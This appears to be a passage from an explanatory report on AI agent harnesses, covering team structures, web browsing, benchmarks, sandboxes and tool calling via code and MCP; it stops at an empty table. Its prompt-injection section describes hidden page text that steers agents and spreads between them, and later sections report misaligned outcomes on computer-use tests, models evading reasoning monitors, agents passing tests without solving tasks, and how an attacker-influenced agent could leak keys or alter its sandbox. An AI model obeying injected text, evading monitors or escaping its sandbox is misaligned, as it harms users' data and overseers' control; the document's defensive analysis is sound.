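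Harnesses also differ in what they pass on in a handoff. AutoAgent prompts its agents to transfer the conversation. In Claude Code, a subagent normally starts with no conversation history. It gets a task message from the lead agent, its role file and the project's standing instructions. This saves tokens, but the subagent can't use a fact that the lead agent left out of the message. The alternative is a fork, which starts with a copy of the whole conversation. According to Anthropic, a fork costs less than a fresh subagent if the task needs all that background, because the provider has already processed and cached the text.

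### Four communication structures

Kim and colleagues define a team's communication structure as a set of links, which are pairs of agents that can exchange messages. They compare a single agent with four such structures. In the table, n is the number of workers and k is the number of turns each worker takes in a round. The lead agent runs r rounds, agents without a lead debate for d rounds, and p is the number of rounds in which workers contact each other directly. The last column uses n = 4, k = 10, r = d = 3 and p = 2.

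| Structure | Links | Model calls | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | None | k | 10 |
| Independent | {(aᵢ, aggregator)} for every worker i | nk + 1 | 41 |
| Centralized | {(lead, aᵢ)} for every worker i | rnk + r | 123 |
| Decentralized | {(aᵢ, aⱼ)} for every pair i ≠ j | dnk + 1 | 121 |
| Hybrid | The centralized links plus some between workers | rnk + r + p | 125 |

Kim and colleagues give these counts as growth rates, so the totals in the example are only approximate. For the hybrid structure they also give (r + p)nk, which comes to 200 here and seems the better estimate if every worker repeats its whole loop in each round of direct contact.

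In the independent structure, the workers never see each other's output. The aggregator in Kim and colleagues' version joins the workers' answers without comparing them or taking a vote. The researchers designed it this way to measure what parallel attempts achieve without coordination.

The number of calls grows in proportion to the number of workers in all four structures, but the number of links doesn't. A team with one lead agent and 999 workers needs 999 links. If all 1,000 agents can contact each other, the number of pairs is

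n(n − 1)/2 = 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500

where n now counts every agent. One more worker adds a single link to the centralized team and 1,000 links to the decentralized one. A link costs nothing until an agent uses it, but even one short message per pair would be half a million messages.

Centralized teams have a different problem because the lead agent has to read every worker's report. If each of the 999 workers returns a report of 1,000 tokens, the reports total 999,000 tokens and nearly fill a million-token context window. One solution is to add layers. If the lead agent starts ten subagents, each of these starts ten more, and those start ten each, the team has 1,110 subagents, but no agent reads more than ten reports. Claude Code allows three layers of subagents by default, although normally no more than 20 subagents can run at once. The drawback of layers is that a finding from the bottom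 one is summarized three times before it reaches the lead agent.

### A generator and a verifier

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes five ways to organize a team. The simplest uses two agents, a generator and a verifier. The generator sends a draft to the verifier, which accepts it or returns it with objections. The generator then revises the draft, and the loop continues until the verifier accepts it or the harness reaches a maximum number of rounds.

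Pairing a generator with a verifier suits work with explicit criteria, such as replies to customers. The verifier can compare each reply with the product documentation and check that it answers every question the customer asked. The usual mistake is to tell the verifier to check whether the draft is "good" without defining the word, and the verifier then tends to approve everything. Even with clear criteria, a verifier may stop after one or two tests pass, so Anthropic recommends instructing it to run the full test suite. The loop can also repeat without progress if the generator can't fix the problems the verifier finds. The harness then needs a fallback, such as returning the best draft with a warning or asking a person.

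### Subagents and teammates

Anthropic recommends that most developers start with the centralized structure, in which a lead agent sends instructions to subagents and gets back short reports. This works well for subtasks that are brief and mostly independent, such as the separate checks in a code review. It tends to fail when one subagent finds something that another one needs. If the security reviewer finds a login flaw that affects the architecture review, for example, the lead agent has to notice the connection and pass the information on. After several such handoffs, important details often disappear.

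For longer work, a team can use persistent teammates. Anthropic's example is moving a large program to a new framework, where each teammate handles one service's code, tests and settings. The teammate keeps what it learns about that service, whereas a new subagent would have to learn it again for every subtask. Each teammate takes a task from a shared list and signals when it has finished. The main danger is that two teammates make incompatible changes without noticing, because the services aren't as separate as they seemed.

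Claude Code has two kinds of worker that illustrate the contrast. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes one kind, the teammate, as experimental, and users have to turn it on.

| | Subagent | Teammate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | One subtask, though the lead agent can resume it | Many tasks, until it shuts down or the session ends |
| Source of work | The agent that started it | The lead agent or the shared task list |
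| Where results go | Back to the agent that started it | To the lead agent, with messages to other teammates along the way |
| Can it start other agents? | Yes, up to the limit on layers | Subagents, but no further teammates |
| Token cost | Lower | Higher |

Each task on the shared list is pending, in progress or completed. A task can depend on others, and teammates can't claim it until those are completed. When a teammate finishes its work, it can take the next available task without asking the lead agent. The harness locks the file while a teammate claims a task so that two teammates can't take the same one. Each agent has a mailbox, which is a file on the user's computer. A message goes to one named recipient, so telling everyone something takes one message per teammate.

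Kim and colleagues would call this a hybrid structure. The direct links matter most when the agents should disagree. In one of Anthropic's examples, a program closes unexpectedly after a single message, and five teammates each investigate a different explanation and try to disprove the others'. A single agent tends to stop at the first plausible cause, and separate subagents might each defend their own explanation without hearing the objections. This is a sensible argument for teammates, but Anthropic offers no measurements to support it.

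A teammate sometimes finishes a task but fails to mark it as complete on the list, which blocks every task that depends on it. Two teammates that edit the same file can overwrite each other's work, so Anthropic advises giving each one its own files. The lead agent may start doing the tasks itself instead of waiting, or decide that the team has finished when it hasn't. Anthropic suggests starting with three to five teammates and five or six tasks for each.

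The harness also limits what a message can authorize. It labels each message as coming from another agent and not from the user, and a teammate can't grant a permission on the user's behalf. A teammate can send a plan to the lead agent for approval, but the harness approves it immediately, without the lead agent reviewing it.

The distinction between subagents and teammates has also become less clear. Subagents can message each other if the lead agent gave them names. If the user has turned on teams, a named subagent usually starts as a teammate, so a team can form without the user asking for one.

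### Message buses and shared stores

In the last two patterns, agents don't need to know who will use their work. With a message bus, an agent publishes an event under a topic, and a router delivers it to every agent that subscribes to that topic. Anthropic's example is a system for computer-security alerts. One agent sorts the alerts and publishes them by type, so that alerts about suspicious network traffic go to one specialist agent and alerts about stolen passwords go to another. Developers can add a specialist for a new kind of threat without changing the existing agents. A bus suits work in which nobody can predict which events will arrive or in what order.

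MetaGPT's shared pool of documents was an early version of this. The architect, for example, uses the product manager's requirements more than the documents from quality assurance. An agent starts work only once it has received everything it depends on.

A message bus typically fails silently. If the router drops an event or sends it to the wrong topic, no agent reports an error, because no agent was expecting that event. Mistakes are also hard to trace when one alert has set off a chain of events across five agents.

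With a shared store, agents share their findings so far by reading from and writing to the same database or set of files, without a router. 1,000 agents need only 1,000 connections to the store. This suits research in which one agent's findings change what the others should look for. If an agent reading academic papers finds an important researcher, for example, the agent reading industry reports might look up that researcher's company without waiting for a lead agent to pass on the name. The work also continues if one agent stops, whereas a team that relies on a lead agent or router can't continue without it.

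Without a lead agent, however, two agents may follow the same clue or work in contradictory directions. Worse, they can get stuck replying to each other's comments on a finding, using tokens without getting closer to an answer. Locks and version histories prevent agents from overwriting each other's files, but they don't stop this loop. Anthropic recommends deciding in advance when the work ends. It could end after a time limit, after a set number of rounds without a new finding, or when an agent with no other job judges that the store contains a good enough answer.

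## How agents search and browse the web

Agents get information from the web with three kinds of tool. A search interface takes a query and returns titles, addresses and short excerpts. A fetcher takes an address and returns the page's text. A controlled browser loads the page as a person's browser would and lets the agent click, type and scroll. Many harnesses offer all three tools, which differ a lot in what they cost to run and what they can reach.

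### Three tools for one fact

Suppose an agent needs to find how much electricity company G, from the earlier example, used in 2024. A search might return ten excerpts of about 100 tokens each, and one might contain a figure. But search engines choose excerpts that match the query, so this one could easily leave out the next sentence, which explains that the figure covers only G's factories.

The fetcher would return that sentence. It downloads the page, removes the menus and formatting, and passes on the text. A long report can come to tens of thousands of tokens, so some harnesses cut the text off at a fixed length, or have a smaller model read the page and return only the relevant parts. Either method can drop the line the agent needs. Simple fetchers also don't run the programs embedded in a page. If G's website loads its figures only after the visitor picks a year from a menu, a simple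 fetcher returns the headings and an empty table.

With a browser, the agent can pick the year, log in, fill in forms and stay logged in from one page to the next. However, every click takes another turn of the loop. The agent can also now change things as well as read them, so a mistake can place an unwanted order rather than just waste a few seconds on a bad search.

An agent also has to know which tool reaches which information. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives the example of an agent searching the web for something that exists only in a company's Slack messages, which can't work however good the queries are. Agents rely mainly on each tool's description to choose the right one. Anthropic had an agent try out a flawed tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's description to help later agents avoid mistakes. Agents that used the new description finished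 their tasks in 40% less time.

### One step in the browser

A model can't see a web page directly, so the harness first has to turn the page into text or an image. For G's page, it might send the model this list of the elements that a visitor can use:

```
[11] link "Sustainability"
[12] menu "Year", selected: 2023
[13] button "Show figures"
[14] link "How we measure energy use"
```

The model replies with an action and a target, such as `select(12, "2024")`. The harness looks up the element it numbered 12, and the browser changes the menu. After a short wait, the harness sends the model a new list. The menu now shows 2024, but the list still has no figure, so the model replies with `click(13)`. The next observation includes the line "Electricity: 410 GWh". Getting the figure for 2025 takes two more turns.

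Much of the difficulty is in the short wait before the harness reads the page. If the harness reads it too early, the model may see 2024 in the menu next to the old figure for 2023, and the wrong number goes into the report without raising an error. The element numbers can also go out of date. If a cookie banner appears and the harness renumbers the elements, 13 may refer to a different button, so the model has to use the latest list.

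Harnesses represent pages in several ways. The token counts below are rough estimates for a hypothetical page with 1,500 elements, 200 of which a visitor can click or type in, assuming 12 tokens per element.

| Representation | What the model receives | Rough cost | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Element list | The 200 usable elements, numbered | 2,400 tokens | Text around the elements, such as the price beside a "Buy" button; layout |
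| Accessibility tree | The structure that browsers build for screen readers, with each element's role, name and state | 18,000 tokens | Unlabeled buttons; charts and maps; anything that only color or position conveys |
| Screenshot | An image of the visible part of the page | 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, more at high resolution | Everything below the visible part; closed menus; where links lead |
| Marked screenshot | The same image with a numbered box around each usable element, often with a short list | A few hundred tokens more than the screenshot | The same, plus text hidden under the marks on crowded pages |

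The full code of a page uses more tokens than any of these. *Prune4Web* puts it at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens for many pages. At each step, its method has the model write a small program that ranks the page's elements by how well they match what the agent is looking for. The model then reads only the top-ranked elements.

The number of tokens a text format uses depends on how much the page contains, while the number a screenshot uses depends on its size in pixels, so a screenshot of a crowded page takes relatively few tokens. But the model then has to give a position, such as 412 pixels from the left and 288 from the top, instead of an element's number, and a slight error can miss a small button. If the harness has shrunk the image to half its width and height, the harness has to double both numbers before clicking.

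Models have become much better at this. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can locate a described button or icon in a screenshot of professional software. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the new model a score of 92.7%, compared with 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The marks that Magentic-One's web worker relied on were close to a necessity a few years ago, but are now more of a convenience.

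No single representation captures everything on a page, so many harnesses combine a screenshot with a text format. Designers also have to decide how long the harness keeps old observations. Suppose the agent takes 40 steps and each observation is an accessibility tree of 18,000 tokens. If every tree stays in the history, the model processes about 18,000 × 40²/2 = 14.4 million tokens over the run. If the harness keeps only the latest tree, the model processes 18,000 × 40 = 720,000, or one-twentieth as many, but the agent has to write down anything it will need from a page before leaving it.

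### Anthropic's research team

Finding G's figures takes one agent a few minutes. A question that needs hundreds of pages would take it much longer, and the pages might not fit in its context window. Anthropic's research feature, which the company described in June 2025, divides such a question among several agents:

1. The lead agent works out an approach and saves its plan outside the context window, because the harness cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan has to survive.
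2. It starts several subagents at once, usually three to five, and gives each one a part of the question.
3. Each subagent searches, judges the results, looks for gaps and writes its next query. It can call three or more tools at the same time.
4. The lead agent combines the subagents' reports. If something is missing, it changes its approach or starts more subagents.
5. A separate citation agent goes through the finished report and the documents, and finds the passage that supports each claim.

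Anthropic contrasts this with an older method, retrieval-augmented generation, which usually fetches the passages most similar to the question and answers from them. A subagent can do more because it can base its next query on what it has just read. For example, if one page names the head of a company, the subagent can search for that name.

Running the subagents and their tools in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. Willison quotes the lead agent's published prompt, which instructs it to do any quick preliminary work itself and leave extensive searching to the subagents.

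The quality of the result depends heavily on the lead agent's instructions. At first, Anthropic let the lead agent write short ones such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. A better instruction for one of the three might read like this (the wording is invented):

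> Find out which kinds of chip are in short supply in 2025 and why. Use manufacturers' reports and trade statistics before news articles. Return a table with the chip, the cause, the source and its date. Another agent is covering the shortage of 2021, so leave that out.

The last sentence does something that the subagent couldn't do for itself, since it can't see what the others are working on.

The lead agent also has to decide how many subagents to use for each question. Early versions sometimes started 50 for a simple question. Anthropic found that agents were bad at judging how many they needed, so it put rules in the prompt. Finding a simple fact gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison gets two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research can get more than ten subagents.

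When a separate agent adds the citations, the lead agent doesn't have to keep track of hundreds of passages while it writes. This should also expose some errors, because the lead agent writes from condensed reports, and a detail that a subagent distorted may turn out to have no supporting passage. But the step can't guarantee that a claim is true, because an agent can match a false claim to a page that contains it.

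### How much the team gained, and what it cost

On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is presumably a relative gain, such as a rise from 40% to 76%. One task was to list all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its subagents and found the answer, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

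This question suits a team unusually well because agents can look up each company's board independently. Anthropic said in mid-2025 that teams have the largest advantage on questions with many independent directions. It considered most coding tasks a worse fit because fewer of their parts can run in parallel, and said that agents were "not yet great" at coordinating in real time. Teams have since completed large coding projects.

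In Anthropic's data, single agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and teams about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. If the ratio was similar in the test, the single agent used roughly a quarter as many tokens as the team. If allowed as many, it might have closed part of the gap, for instance by making several attempts or by clearing its context window and carrying on. Moonshot's comparison for Kimi K2.5 suggests that it would have, because a single agent that discarded its old history came within 3.5 points of the swarm.

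Anthropic explains the gain by saying that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". Its evidence comes from BrowseComp, where the number of tokens, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95% of the variance in performance. The number of tokens alone explained 80%.

The 80% figure doesn't show that tokens matter more than the model, although people often cite it that way. The share of variance that a factor explains depends on how much that factor varied in the data. If some runs used a hundred times as many tokens as others, while the models were all fairly similar, tokens would explain most of the variance even if a better model helped a great deal. Anthropic reports that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget of Sonnet 3.7 did.

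Newer models leave less room for teams to improve on a single agent on BrowseComp. According to R&D World (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% in June as a single agent and 93.3% as a team. The gain is only 5.3 points, but the team made 44% fewer errors.

### Four benchmarks and their current scores

BrowseComp is one of four benchmarks often used in work on web agents, each testing rather different abilities. Its questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. The question writers typically started from a fact and described it through several vague clues, so that no single search would lead to it. An agent has to generate candidate answers and rule them out one by one. It seldom needs to click or type on a page, so search and fetch tools are usually enough. BrowseComp-Plus, which researchers use to compare team structures, replaces the live web with a fixed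 collection of documents.

GAIA also asks for short answers, but it tests whether an agent can combine tools more than whether it can find something obscure.

WebArena and OSWorld test whether agents can carry out tasks on a computer. WebArena uses imitation websites. On one of them, a shop, the agent might have to change a product's price, and a program then checks whether the price in the shop's database is right. OSWorld gives the agent a desktop computer with a spreadsheet, an image editor and other applications, and a program usually checks the result, such as the saved spreadsheet. These checks are stricter than asking the agent whether it has finished.

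Most scores for late 2026 come from the companies that make the models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the model of that name with several rivals on the newest version of OSWorld. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates the model to November 9.

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Scores in the second half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp | 78.4% (Kimi K2.5 swarm) | GPT-6 Astra 91.5%, Claude Opus 5 90.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 90.4%, Claude Fable 5 87.4% |
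| OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks, partial credit | None; new version | Claude Fable 5.2 89.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 87.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 81.5%, GPT-6 Astra 79.5% |
| GAIA | 38.0% (Magentic-One, 2024); 80% (best system by July 2025) | Not in OpenAI's or Anthropic's tables |
| WebArena | 32.8% (Magentic-One, 2024) | Not in OpenAI's or Anthropic's tables |

The BrowseComp figures are from an OpenAI table that doesn't show whether any of them involved a team. The four models score within about four points of each other, so the benchmark no longer separates the best models well. WANDR, a newer test of agentic search, still does. Anthropic reports 82.1% for Fable 5.2, 72.3% for Opus 5.5 and 68.7% for Fable 5.1 on WANDR's more lenient score. None of these tables includes the two newer models from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

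OSWorld scores are easy to misread. The benchmark has had several versions, and their scores can't be compared with one another. Mythos 5 scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified in June. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in OpenAI's table and 79.5% on OSWorld 2.1 in Anthropic's. Scores on 2.0 and 2.1 also include partial credit, so Fable 5.2's score of 89.3% doesn't mean it completed 89.3% of the tasks. Both companies used only the tasks that work without an internet connection. These tasks test how well a model operates programs, but leave out slow websites, blocked pages and everything else that makes the live web difficult.

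Speed also matters, since people may not want to wait for a slow agent. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task in OSWorld 2.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%.

### Failures on the live web

Websites often block automated visitors, or ask them to log in or prove that they are human. If a fetcher returns the text of the blocking page as if it were the requested page, the agent may report that company G publishes no electricity figures when it never saw the right page. A good harness recognizes common blocking pages and returns an explicit error, so the agent can look for another source or ask the user for help.

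Pages also change while a team is working. Two subagents that read the same share price an hour apart may report different numbers, and the lead agent can't tell whether one of them made a mistake. Asking each subagent to record when it read a figure solves most of this problem.

Submitting a form twice is a more serious error. Suppose an agent clicks "Pay", the shop takes 20 seconds to respond, and the harness gives up after 10 and reports a timeout. The timeout doesn't show whether the payment went through, and if the agent clicks again, the user may pay twice. The agent should check the list of orders before trying again. Some websites prevent this by giving each form a unique number and ignoring a second submission with the same number, but an agent can't count on that.

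Even a careful agent can submit the same form twice when it works in a team. Magentic-One's harness clears the workers' histories before each new plan. If a worker has already sent a form and the lead agent didn't record this in the ledger, the new plan may well include sending it again.

Poor sources are harder to notice because nothing visibly fails. People testing Anthropic's research system found that early versions consistently preferred content farms, sites that mass-produce articles to rank high in search results. The agents tended to miss academic papers and specialists' personal blogs because these ranked lower. Adding advice on source quality to the prompts helped. Anthropic also had a language model grade the system's reports on accuracy, citations, completeness, source quality and sensible tool use, but it gives the preference for content farms as an example of a problem that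 human testers find when automated tests don't.

Parallel searching can make bad sources look better than they are. If three subagents each find a different article based on the same press release, the lead agent receives what looks like three independent confirmations. The overlap is easier to spot when reports name the original source of each figure.

Agents also stop searching too early or too late. An agent might accept a person who fits three of the four clues in a BrowseComp question, or list the boards of 40 companies and overlook the rest. Anthropic's early agents often searched too long, either continuing after they had enough information or looking endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Both errors happen because an agent can't know what is on the pages it hasn't opened.

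For lists, a fairly good solution is for the agent to find out how many items there should be and then check them off. Obscure facts usually have no total to check against, so harnesses rely on rough limits, such as Anthropic's rules for the number of tool calls. Better queries also help. Agents tend to start with long, specific queries that return few results, which can look like evidence that the information doesn't exist. Anthropic prompts its agents to start with short, broad queries and then narrow the search.

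### Prompt injection

Some pages contain text that an agent mistakes for an instruction. This is called prompt injection when somebody put the text there to influence the agent. For instance, a hotel's website might include a sentence telling AI systems to rank that hotel above all others, and an agent might obey it. A person comparing hotels would dismiss the sentence or never see it, because text can be part of a page but invisible on the screen.

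The underlying problem is that the model receives the user's request and the hotel's page as one sequence of tokens, whereas an ordinary program separates instructions from data much more strictly. A harness can mark the page as untrusted, and developers can train models to ignore commands in such text. Both help, but the model still processes all the text in the same way and might misjudge which parts to follow.

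The harm an injection can do depends on the agent's tools. If the agent can only search and write a summary, the worst result is a misleading summary. An agent logged in to the user's email could reveal private messages or send new ones. Even an agent that only reads pages can leak information from any private documents in its context window, because every request to a website sends some data out.

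In a team, injected text can spread from one agent to another. A subagent that reads the hotel's page may repeat the instruction in its report, and the lead agent may be more likely to follow it there than on the page itself. Large teams also read more pages. If one page in 10,000 contained an instruction that the agents would follow, a team that read 1,000 pages would have a 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5% chance of following at least one.

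But a team can also help contain the problem. One agent can read the pages without access to private data or to tools that change anything. It returns only a few fixed fields, such as two electricity figures and their year, and the harness checks that these are numbers before passing them on. This check stops instructions from getting through, though it doesn't catch false numbers. The reading agent also can't report anything that doesn't have a field.

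Measured rates of misbehavior have fallen in 2026. OpenAI tested models on computer-use tasks that it had selected because they tend to provoke misbehavior, and counted how often the result was misaligned:

| Model | Misaligned outcomes | With automatic review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | Not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | Not reported |
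| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

These numbers are only indirect evidence about prompt injection, because they cover misbehavior in general and OpenAI doesn't break them down by cause. OpenAI also chose the tasks itself, so the comparison with Anthropic's models deserves some caution. The tasks are much harder than ordinary ones, so 2.4% isn't an estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra misbehaves in normal use.

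The last column shows the effect of automatic review, a safeguard outside the agent that can block an action. It removed about four-fifths of the bad outcomes for GPT-5.6 Sol but only a quarter for GPT-6 Astra. This may be because the stronger model's remaining errors are hard for a reviewer to recognize.

OpenAI also has a confirmation policy for its products and uses classifiers that monitor the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorized. In ChatGPT, the user may then get to review the action, but for developers who call the model from their own programs, the task ends. OpenAI acknowledges that these checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring, so the classifiers may have to rely more on the model's actions.

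Asking the user to confirm every payment or message is a simple defense against prompt injection that doesn't depend on recognizing the attack. It works less well if the agent asks so often that the user approves everything without reading. A sandbox protects the computer the agent runs on, but it can't undo an order the agent has placed on a website where the user was logged in.

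## How agents write and run code

Most harnesses let an agent write and run programs. With a program, the agent can do exact arithmetic, process files too large for its context window, and build and test software. A program can also call the agent's other tools, which often takes far fewer tokens than having the model call them one at a time.

### One cycle

In the electricity example, the team collects its figures in a file, and the coder writes a short program to calculate each company's growth:

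```
import csv
for row in csv.DictReader(open("figures.csv")):
    old, new = float(row["2024"]), float(row["2025"])
    print(row["company"], round(new / old - 1, 3))
```

The harness saves this as `growth.py` and runs it with the shell command `python growth.py`. A shell is a program that accepts commands as lines of text, and agents also use it to move files, search folders and install software. The harness collects what the program prints, any error message, and the exit code, a number that is normally 0 if the program finished without an error. The model then receives something like this:

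```
A 0.064
B -0.021
growth.py, line 3: ValueError: could not convert string to float: '1,180'
exit code: 1
```

The message gives the line and the value that caused the failure. C's figures contain commas, which Python doesn't accept in a number, so the model adds an instruction to remove them and the harness runs the program again. This time it prints all ten growth rates. The repair takes one more turn and perhaps a hundred tokens.

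Programmers built this kind of feedback long before language models existed. A compiler, which translates a program into a form the computer can run, rejects many mistakes within seconds. A test suite compares the program's results with the expected ones. An agent can therefore try several repairs quickly and restore an earlier version of the files if they fail. Web research has no equivalent, because no program can detect that an agent has overlooked a better source.

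### What passing the tests leaves out

Tests catch only the faults their writers thought of, and an agent can sometimes pass them without solving the problem. Even when a solution is genuine and passes, the software's maintainers might reject it, for example because it duplicates existing code or ignores the project's conventions.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark for this wider standard. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks for the projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The agent gets a fairly informal request and has to infer the rest from the existing code. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one part of the program, a thorough agent also fixes the same bug in a similar part that nobody mentioned.

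Each solution gets a weighted score on a list of criteria, or zero if it fails any criterion marked as blocking. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the previous version averaged the scores of five attempts per task and gave zero to any attempt that used the internet unfairly, such as by looking up the solution.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | Not reported |
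| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | Not reported |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

The scores for Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon come from Anthropic, and the others from Cognition. Neither company gives a score for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra. In the new version, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code, and the weaker models' scores fell the most. Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by 10 points on the old version and leads by 28 on the new one.

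The scores include partial credit, as on OSWorld 2.1. Since no attempt can score more than 100%, Fable 5.2 must have met every blocking criterion in at least about half of its attempts, and probably in more. Human changes might not score 100% either. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, and Cognition's reviewers often found edge cases that the accepted versions had missed.

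### Where the code runs

A program with a mistake in it can delete files or publish private data, so the harness usually runs an agent's code in a sandbox. The sandbox can restrict four things:

| | Typical restriction | What it helps prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files | The agent can write only inside the project's folder | Damage to the user's other files |
| Network | Every connection goes through a proxy, a relay that passes on only those to approved addresses | Leaks and downloads of harmful software |
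| Processes | Any program that the agent's code starts has the same limits | Getting around the limits by starting another program |
| Credentials | Passwords and access keys stay outside | Theft or misuse of the keys |

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox must restrict both file and network access. An agent under an attacker's influence could send out the user's private keys if its network access were unrestricted. Without file restrictions, it could change the files that enforce the sandbox and get network access that way.

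An agent may need a key for some tasks, such as uploading code to GitHub. In the web version of Claude Code, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the real key, and the agent's software identifies itself with a weaker one. The proxy attaches the real key only after checking that the upload goes to the permitted branch of the project.

Sandboxes also differ in strength. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, code from the chat service claude.ai runs in a container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code uses the operating system's own restrictions on the user's computer. Claude Cowork, a product for office work, uses a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. It can access only the folders the user has shared. This is safer for users who can't judge a shell command, but the security software that companies install on their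 computers couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. At first, the agent's loop also ran inside it, so the agent couldn't reply if the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the loop outside and left only the code execution inside.

If the harness starts a new program for each call, the program's variables disappear when it ends, but its files remain. The agent can save the ten growth rates to a file and draw the chart from that file in a later call. Other harnesses keep one Python interpreter running, so later code can still use earlier variables. Background programs, such as a test server, may also keep running between calls. When the session ends, claude.ai discards the container's files, while Claude Code's changes stay on the user's computer.

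### Programs that call other tools

Suppose company A has 50 sites, and the agent needs their total electricity use. A tool called `get_site` returns the record of one site. The model could call it 50 times and add up the figures, or it could write this:

```
total = 0
for i in range(1, 51):
    total += get_site(i)["electricity_mwh"]
print(total)
```

The harness makes `get_site` available inside the sandbox as an ordinary function. The token counts in the table assume 1,000 tokens for the request and tool descriptions, 50 for each direct call, 400 for each record, 80 for the program and 20 for its output. They exclude the final answer.

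| Method | Model calls | Tokens added to the history | Total input tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One direct call per turn | 51 | 50 × 450 = 22,500 | 51 × 1,000 + 450 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 624,750 |
| 50 direct calls in one turn | 2 | 22,500 | 1,000 + 23,500 = 24,500 |
| One program | 2 | 100 | 1,000 + 1,100 = 2,100 |

The program uses about 1/300 as much input as the turn-by-turn method and 1/12 as much as the parallel calls. Caching makes repeated input cheaper, so the price differs by less than 300-fold. The program also adds the numbers exactly, whereas a model that reads 50 records has to do the sum itself or copy all 50 figures into a calculator.

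Writing and running code as a general method for language-model agents began with CodeAct, which *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested on 17 models. Earlier systems had generated code to control robots and game characters, but most used a fixed set of commands and had little ability to adjust to the results. CodeAct agents write every action in Python. Models are trained on a lot of Python, and a Python program can store results, repeat steps and use existing software packages.

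On 82 tasks that typically required several tools, 12 of the 17 models had their highest success rate when they wrote their actions as code. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text, and 52.4% with JSON, the structured format that most tool calls use. It also needed fewer turns with code (an average of 5.5, compared with 7.7 for text and 7.6 for JSON). However, Claude Instant, a small model of the time, solved more tasks with JSON (31.7%) than with code (20.7%), and most of the open models solved so few tasks in any format that the comparison means little for them.

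### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools, which Anthropic launched in November 2024. Without a standard, developers have to write separate code for every combination of agent and service. With MCP, a server offers a service's tools in a common format, and any harness that follows the protocol can use them. The harness first requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns a definition of each one, with a name, a description and the parameters it accepts:

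```
{ "name": "get_site",
  "description": "Returns the electricity record of one site.",
  "inputSchema": { "type": "object",
                   "properties": { "id": { "type": "integer" } },
                   "required": ["id"] } }
```

The harness normally puts the tool definitions in the model's context window. When the model calls `get_site` with an id of 7, the harness sends the tool's name and the id to the server, which runs the tool and returns the record.

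When an agent has hundreds or thousands of tools and calls them directly, the definitions alone can take hundreds of thousands of tokens, as Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* pointed out in November 2025. Every result also passes through the model. To copy the transcript of a two-hour meeting from Google Drive to a customer database, for example, the model has to read the whole transcript and then write it out again, which could add 50,000 tokens. It may also make copying mistakes.

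Anthropic suggested presenting each tool as a file of code. The agent looks through the folders, reads the few definitions it needs, and writes a program that passes data directly from one service to another. In Anthropic's example, which moves a transcript between two services, this cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000. This is a single favorable case, and much of the saving comes from loading fewer definitions, which a search function for tools can do without the agent writing any code.

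The harness can also keep customers' email addresses out of the context window by replacing them with placeholders, then restore the real addresses when the program sends them to the next tool. The agent can save a program that works and reuse it in later tasks.

### Measurements from 2026

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, compared calling tools directly with writing programs that call them. The tests used 119 tasks in a simulated office with 42 tools, and three models small enough to run on one machine. Rai also tested what happens when the model knows a tool's name and parameters but not what its results look like.

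| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | Nemotron-3-Nano |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
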